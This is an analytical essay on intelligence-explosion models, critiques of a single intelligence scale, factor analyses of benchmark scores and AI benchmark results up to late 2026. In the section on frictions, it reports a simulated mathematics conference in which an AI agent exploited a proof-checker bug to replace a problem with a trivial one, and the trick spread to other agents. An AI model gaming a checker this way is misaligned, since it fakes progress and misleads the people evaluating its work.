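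The size of each step also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that a quantity that rises in steps becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the waiting times between steps have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example that fails the condition on gains, in which each generation improves by half the last change and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Such a system could take infinitely many steps within 16 years and would only have doubled its intelligence by the end.

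Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time that AI takes to build a better successor. If generation time has a minimum above zero, no amount of improvement per generation can produce a singularity. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If it instead adds its square once a year, it is finite on every date, although it grows extremely fast, from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in year 5.

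Ord's examples of real generation times range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

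### Growth that depends on the level already reached

Many models of self-improvement leave out separate steps and use one equation for the level of intelligence, I:

dI/dt = cIᵃ

The exponent a describes the strength of the feedback, in that doubling I multiplies the speed of improvement by 2ᵃ. The table starts from I = 1 with c = 0.1 per year.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
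| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

In all three columns, AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Only the last column contains a singularity, and at year 5 realistic measurement error would make it hard to distinguish from the other two. For a above 1, the singularity comes at year 1/(c(a − 1)). If a were 1.01 instead of 1.5, it would come after 1,000 years, so an exponent above 1 does not imply that anything dramatic will happen soon.

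In this equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is because the equation uses powers of I. If the speed of improvement is instead proportional to I × log(I), growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. The nth doubling then takes about 1/n as long as the first, as in the series 8/n. Ord found that Kurzweil considered this form more plausible than one that leads to infinity.

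A singularity can also result from the choice of measure. Suppose engineers rate an AI by its average working time between mistakes on a set of tasks. If its error rate falls to zero on some date, this measure becomes infinite on that date, even though the AI has only reached 100% accuracy on those tasks.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The equations describe what happens if feedback is strong. Good argued in 1965 that such feedback will occur. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

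The part of Good's argument before "unquestionably" is nearly true by definition. But a machine that designs a successor only 1% better than itself satisfies his premises, and the premises allow later gains to keep shrinking so that intelligence approaches a ceiling.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the missing steps. He used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is itself a stage model:

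1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise assumes that people will build AI by a method they can easily improve. Machine learning is probably such a method, but brain simulation may not be, because making a simulation more accurate only makes it a closer copy of the same brain.

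The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the original. Chalmers considers this possibility perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He points out that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

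Proportionate gains at regular intervals produce exponential growth, so even the full thesis does not imply a mathematical singularity. Chalmers gets one by adding a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If human-level AIs take two years to double computing speed, and then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop this process and does not include infinite growth in his definition of a singularity.

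Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers was careful not to define it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made his conclusion almost empty. People who say that a singularity is only a matter of time drop the condition about defeaters. Even a small risk of a permanent defeater makes a difference over a long wait. If AI has a 5% chance each year of reaching the last stage, and a 1% chance each year of meeting something that ends research for good, the probability that it ever reaches the last stage is about 83%.

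Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors was against their interests.

He also gives a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence, and so doesn't need the single-scale assumption. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. However, someone has to establish the link for each of those abilities. An explosion in programming skill might lead to an explosion in scientific ability but little change in wisdom.

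### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the growth claimed after that point. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

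Thorstad then gives five reasons to doubt that AI could grow fast enough for long enough. He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that claims of such rapid growth are extraordinary, meaning very unlikely before one looks at the evidence, and need correspondingly strong evidence. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take 20 years. In Bostrom's model, it rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then slow down, as world population did after a famous projection that it would become infinite in 2026.

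The best reply is to defend a smaller claim. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. One claim that doesn't require infinite growth is Davidson and Houlden's estimate, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), of a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress at the current rate into one year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise defines an explosion as years of advances in months or less, and treats the evidence that one could happen as preliminary. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has much less force against these smaller claims, but they also fall short of what Bostrom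 and Kurzweil predicted.

### Returns to AI research

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose about 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the work to AI will not remove it.

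The reply concedes the point and asks how strong the effect is. Economists who study growth often use this equation, which Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δLᶿA¹⁻ᵝ, with θ usually written λ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. In that case, the growth rate of A falls as A rises if the number of human researchers is fixed.

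The result can change if AI does the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let C be a fixed stock of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives growth proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). The exponent corresponds to a in the earlier growth equation, and it is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. When r is above 1, the model produces what Davidson has called a "software-only singularity", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

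Suppose λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 6.3 years. If β is 1, then r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so AI improves forever at a falling rate. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad's evidence that research productivity declines shows that β is above 0, but not that it is larger than λ.

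His own example of computer chips illustrates the difference. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they went through about 21 doublings, while research effort went through only about four. In this model, when growth is steady, r equals the doublings in capacity divided by the doublings in effort, which is roughly 5 and far above 1. This doesn't mean chips could have improved themselves, because each new generation also required more expensive factories, and more transistors do not automatically mean more research. But an 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years is easy to achieve if the supply of researchers can grow with the technology. Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They add that this speeds up only the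 thinking, since the researchers still have to run experiments.

Nobody has a precise estimate of r for frontier AI. One of the estimates that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use has a 90% confidence interval of 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with both a slowdown and an explosion.

A critic in the same reader comments also disputed the assumption that L = CA, objecting that running many copies of one AI is unlike hiring many different people because all the copies have the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about copying a talented engineer called Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number but expected a company made up only of Avas to suffer from groupthink.

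Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the assumption in standard growth models that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. This is implausible at extreme numbers, because people or AIs have to divide research into useful tasks and then combine the results. The article still concludes that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, so its argument is more about timing than outcome.

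Other models add feedback from outside AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in several sectors and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. If generation times have a minimum, as Ord expects, actual growth under these conditions would be very fast but finite.

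Economists have also asked whether explosive economic growth requires explosive progress in research. The 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation* rates it "very unlikely" that unexpectedly hard research would block explosive growth, partly because a growing economy can keep adding computing power. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. These results are about economic output, which could grow explosively even if the economy only built more machines of the same intelligence.

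### Bottlenecks, physical limits and the measurement of intelligence

Thorstad also objects that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the job gets done only ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power may all be hard to speed up a thousandfold.

The limit of ten rises to 100 if the part that AI cannot speed up shrinks from 10% to 1%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), as technology improves, research capacity ultimately rises at the slower of two rates, one for effective compute and one for the loosening of constraints as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. This answers Thorstad if AI keeps taking over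 the remaining tasks, but not if some fixed part of research, such as waiting for a physical experiment, always takes the same amount of time.

Physical limits are a stronger objection to infinite growth than to superintelligence. Thorstad notes that the most advanced transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips already risk overheating. Chalmers agrees that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think humans are near the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had just reached it. Software can also improve on the same hardware.

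Even so, the feedback loops most likely to sustain accelerating progress may be the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a probability of about 50% that better software could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. The last two loops run through factories, where each cycle takes a long time.

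Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

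For chess and Go, that finding depends on the scale. Researchers measure strength in Elo points, which Ord points out are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points multiplies their odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Ord also shows that taking the logarithm of a quantity never removes a singularity, because if the quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

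That second point is correct but of limited practical use. In the earlier example with a = 1.5, I is about 53 million one day before it becomes infinite, so its base-10 logarithm is only 7.7. If useful intelligence behaves like the logarithm, almost all of the explosion happens in a final moment that no physical process would reach.

Defenders of the returns models can reply that the models measure efficiency, which has a natural unit, and do not need to measure intelligence. Ord accepts this but concludes that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor, and that nobody has yet properly modeled an explosion in intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Thorstad's objection therefore remains the hardest to answer for anyone arguing that more efficient AI researchers would lead to minds orders of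 magnitude more intelligent than ours.

### Google DeepMind's pathways and frictions

Genewein and colleagues consider hyperbolic growth possible in principle but, citing Thorstad, regard it as a strong assumption that such growth would be sustained. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, models and data; new kinds of algorithm; large groups of cooperating AIs; and recursive self-improvement. Only the first has a historical record that forecasters can fit a curve to. They think self-improvement could lead to an explosion, an early end to progress, or anything in between.

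The routes can run in parallel, so eventual arrival requires only one of the four to succeed, whereas a sequence of four transitions requires every one to succeed. If each route had an independent 50% chance, the probability of at least one succeeding would be 94%. The routes are not independent, however, because the same obstacle can block several of them. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions and something that might counter each one.

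| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Demand for money, chips and energy outgrows supply | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks | Today's approach cannot reach AGI | Further research, which weaker AI can help with |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
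| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman abilities fast enough | AI that creates tests and helps people give feedback |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The evaluation problem would affect self-improvement most directly, because a loop that optimizes for a faulty test can raise its score without becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

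The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. Confirming new concepts may also require physical experiments, which would make the speed of self-improvement depend on how fast chemical reactions run and organisms grow.

Genewein and colleagues describe a race between forces that accelerate research and forces that slow it down, but they do not estimate how strong any of the frictions will be. In such a race, the outcome depends on a small difference between two growth rates. Suppose AI increases the effective research effort by 60% a year. If the effort needed for each advance grows by 50% a year, the pace of advances nearly doubles in ten years. If it grows by 70%, the pace falls by almost half. An error of a few percentage points in either estimate could turn a forecast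 of acceleration into one of decline.

Ord sketches how such a race might end. At first, human researchers set the pace and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could be the limit of intelligence itself, or a far lower one set by the available hardware, training data or type of algorithm. During the faster-than-exponential phase, a hyperbola could fit the data well and give a precise date for a singularity, even though none would occur.

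## Studies of whether AI abilities fit one scale and arrive in a fixed order

The equations for self-improving AI treat intelligence, or at least the efficiency of AI software, as a single number that rises over time. Thorstad disputed how fast that number could rise, but accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute that idea, arguing that people and machines differ in too many ways to rank on one scale, and that "human-level" therefore does not name a definite stage that AI could reach.

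### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human-level standard keeps shifting. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. The standard is also vague, because nobody knows how much each strength or weakness should count. Someone could sort all thinking into kinds of task, give each kind a weight and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56. Someone else could choose different weights and get a very different number, with about as good a claim to be measuring general intelligence.

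They also call the standard "arguably unprincipled", because it favors whatever humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions and can hold very little in working memory. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But humans would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and a language model on a server would fail in a desert with no power source. Comparing their generality requires deciding which environments count and how much, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to decide.

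The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a theoretical guide, is an attempt to weight tasks in a principled way, by counting simpler ones more heavily. However, a task's simplicity depends partly on the programming language used to describe it, and the tasks that are simplest for a computer are not necessarily the ones people care about.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a similar case earlier in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. Biologists have replaced that ladder with a branching tree, on which every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly argues that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, but that there is no scientific evidence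 for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

Another of Kelly's claims has held up less well. He argued that engineers always face tradeoffs, so a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialized ones. But language models that had only learned to predict the next word in web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes.

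Kelly also found no evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels. He said that each new level requires exponentially more complexity and that engineers are making exponential progress, so "we can expect to add levels linearly". This is a stage model with a steady pace, and it assumes that AI progress can be divided into countable levels.

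Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are superhuman at some tasks and far below human ability at others. Schneider counts today's chatbots among them. To make these chatbots match an ordinary person at every task, engineers would have to make them worse at what they do best. She warns that anyone who expects AI that acts just like us to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel share this concern but prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because "savant" has been used to stereotype autistic people.

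These arguments make it hard to date AGI, but they don't show that people will keep an advantage. Suppose a skilled person scores 100 in each of mathematics, vision and manual work, and AI gains a fixed number of points a year in each. The last three columns average the AI's scores with different weights. The office average counts mathematics for 70%, vision for 20% and manual work for 10%, while the workshop average swaps the weights of mathematics and manual work.

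| Year | Mathematics | Vision | Manual work | Office average | Equal average | Workshop average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 98 | 67 | 38 |
| 2 | 150 | 80 | 45 | 126 | 92 | 63 |
| 3 | 180 | 100 | 70 | 153 | 117 | 87 |
| 4 | 210 | 120 | 95 | 181 | 142 | 112 |
| 5 | 240 | 140 | 120 | 208 | 167 | 136 |

AI reaches human level in year 2, 3 or 4, depending on how the three kinds of work are weighted, and no fact about the AI settles which date is right. By year 5 the weights no longer matter, because AI is ahead of people at all three. Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, so applying his definition requires a comparison in each domain but no overall score.

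Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better at some tasks for as long as human and machine architectures differ, but this doesn't follow from the difference alone. In year 5 the AI's profile is still very uneven, with a score in mathematics twice its score in manual work, but its lowest score is above the person's. Whether real AI will have lasting weaknesses depends on engineering and investment.

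A few lasting weaknesses in AI might not matter much. The Technium points out that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical feat, although machines as a group can. Even so, machines took over most heavy lifting.

### What factor analysis finds in benchmark scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single scale would be easier to defend if performance in many domains depended on one measurable ability. Psychologists have looked for such an ability in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

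Their main tool is factor analysis, which, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. In the simplest version, a test-taker's score on test j is:

scoreⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here g is the test-taker's level on the common factor, λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on it, and eⱼ is everything specific to that test. If scores and g are scaled to have a variance of 1, the factor accounts for λⱼ² of the variance in test j. For example, it accounts for 81% of the variance in a test with λ = 0.9. That test's correlation with a test that has λ = 0.8 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers use the correlations to work out how many factors they need and how strong each one is. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible.

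Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that, in people, the largest factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. They applied the method to AI by treating each language model as a person taking a set of tests. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing those too similar to each other.

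Other researchers used different samples. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied models released between 2020 and early 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from a public leaderboard. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models, of which 19 had results on all five core tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and doctoral-level science. Epoch AI included models with at least eight scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later and estimated the missing scores.

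| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor: 66%; also a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component: 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | One component: about half; a borderline second one |

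The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the first principal component tends to capture a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. If K tests all have the same correlation r with each other, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With r = 0.5, it is 60% for five tests and 52% for 27. Even five uncorrelated tests would give 20%.

The studies also disagree less than their different numbers of factors suggest. Burnell and colleagues call their three factors comprehension, language modeling (predicting text) and reasoning. These factors correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a broader general factor could lie behind all three. A sample of 29 AI models is also small for 27 tests, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The *ADELE technical blog* uses the conflict between this study and Ilić and Gignac's to argue that factor analysis requires tests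 covering most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people.

Even so, Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Such training may improve one ability and weaken another, a difference that would not be visible on a single scale.

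Epoch AI found something similar in its second component, which is higher for models that are good at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that AI models now gain ability in one area at the expense of another, but most of his evidence is a result of how he calculated it. After he removed the common component, seven of the ten pairs of tests had negative correlations, and the average was −0.24. The five tests have almost equal weight in that component, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to nearly zero, and a model with a positive score on one test must have negative scores elsewhere.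 Five scores that add up to zero and have equal variance have an average correlation of −0.25 even if no ability comes at the expense of another.

Competition mathematics and doctoral-level science had a leftover correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding had one of 0.53. These pairings suggest some specialization, but Krakauer could not statistically confirm a second factor in any sample large enough to test.

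### Why a common factor need not be one kind of intelligence

Ilić and Gignac stress that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to a pattern of correlations that appears among people of both low and high ability. A strong general factor among AI models is therefore no evidence of how close they are to human level. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the models have intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new problems, or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

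Some of the correlation arises because newer AI models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time on each test, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which still leaves a strong common component.

Krakauer also compared models released close together. The share was 92% for seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for seven released from April to September 2024. He concludes that models became less alike as companies tried different designs, but each group had only seven models, so much of the drop could be due to which ones were included.

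Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results for both very old and very new models will show higher correlations, because the very new models outrank the very old ones on almost any test.

Another possible explanation is that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for model size, as Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence test scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found also correlate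 with model size, at 0.49 to 0.70.

A defender of stage models could accept all this and still predict broad progress from model size alone, if making models larger improves every ability. That forecast doesn't require a single underlying intelligence. But its single scale then measures resources, and the forecast holds only while developers keep adding resources and the additions keep helping with every kind of task.

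Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. The difference matters for self-improvement. In the deep world, an AI that got better at AI research would also get better at other tasks, whereas in the contingent world someone would have to pay for each improvement separately.

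One way to tell the worlds apart would be to give models an unusual test that no developer had prepared them for and see whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

A common factor also ranks the AI models it was calculated from without measuring how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the problem to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

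The most serious limit is that these factors describe differences among AI models, and people may not fit on the same scale. A single scale assigns each test one difficulty, and everyone does better on easier tests. If people do better on test A than on test B, and AI models do the reverse, no pair of difficulties can fit both groups. The AI models could still rank in the same order on both tests, and factor analysis of their scores would then show one strong factor.

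*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single strong factor in benchmark scores. It also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with people: pattern puzzles, a test of spatial memory and a card-sorting test whose rule keeps changing. People got about 81% of the pattern puzzles right when the puzzles were pictures, and 43% when they were written symbols with multiple-choice answers. The models did better on the text version.

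The researchers then measured how well each model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses matched people's. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had correlations of 0.72 and 0.79 with the human pattern, about as high as the correlations between people. For the other eight models, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so they tended to do relatively well where people struggled. The two exceptions may mean that AI will become more humanlike as it improves, but the study had at most 11 human participants per test, too few to say.

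### Easy questions and consistent answers

By November 2026, the best models could answer most questions that people find easy, but not always consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front are not steaming.

The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one AI model had failed it during development. They wrote several versions of each question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture. Four people then tried the original version using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers discarded the whole set if fewer than three of the four people answered the original correctly, or if a later quality check found a problem such as an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. This left 136 sets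 of four related questions.

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows the five best models.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and rule-following | All 16 right, vision |
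|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The five models averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been random, it would have done so in only about 70%. Its errors were instead concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so inconsistency does not quite describe its problem. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it sometimes did.

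These results do not show that the best models are less reliable than people. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try scores of all five models. Nobody asked people to give 16 answers in a row, but if their errors were random, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. The choice of questions also favored people, since the researchers used only questions that some AI model got wrong and most of the human testers found easy.

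The exam is better evidence about which tasks are difficult for people and for AI. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. The 18 models averaged 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. People did better on vision, averaging 84%, than on mathematics and rule-following, where they averaged 76%. They were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64.

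These human figures cover all 315 original questions, before the researchers removed those people found hard, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Choosing questions that AI models had answered incorrectly could also have distorted the order. But the five models that the researchers used while writing the questions showed the same reversal on all 315, so it doesn't come from comparing different sets.

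Extra thinking time also helped some abilities much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to reason, the share of families it answered perfectly fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. Using more computing power when answering did little for vision, the model's worst ability, even though it looks like a general way to make AI smarter.

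In 8% of the wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or solved a famous puzzle instead of the altered version they were given. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that anyone who concludes from a silly mistake that a model isn't intelligent at all is assuming a single scale, on which failing an easy task means failing harder ones too. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

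### Predicted orders and the record to late 2026

If people and AI find different things difficult, human development is a poor guide to the order in which AI will acquire abilities. OpenAI's five levels (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations) also shift from abilities to something closer to uses of AI, and a use at one level does not always require the level below it. Many people without doctorates work independently, so an AI agent need not first reason like someone with a PhD. A grocery store or a taxi company can run well without inventing anything. AI might therefore do the work of some organizations before it can innovate, or innovate before anyone can trust it to work alone for days.

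The record so far gives OpenAI's order some support. If a level begins when general-purpose AI first does something of that kind, chatbots came first, models that reason step by step followed in 2024, and agents came into wider use in 2025. In 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kelly and colleagues also mention AI-assisted progress, again with formal verification, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The sequence matches Altman's 2025 prediction that agents would come before systems capable of novel insights.

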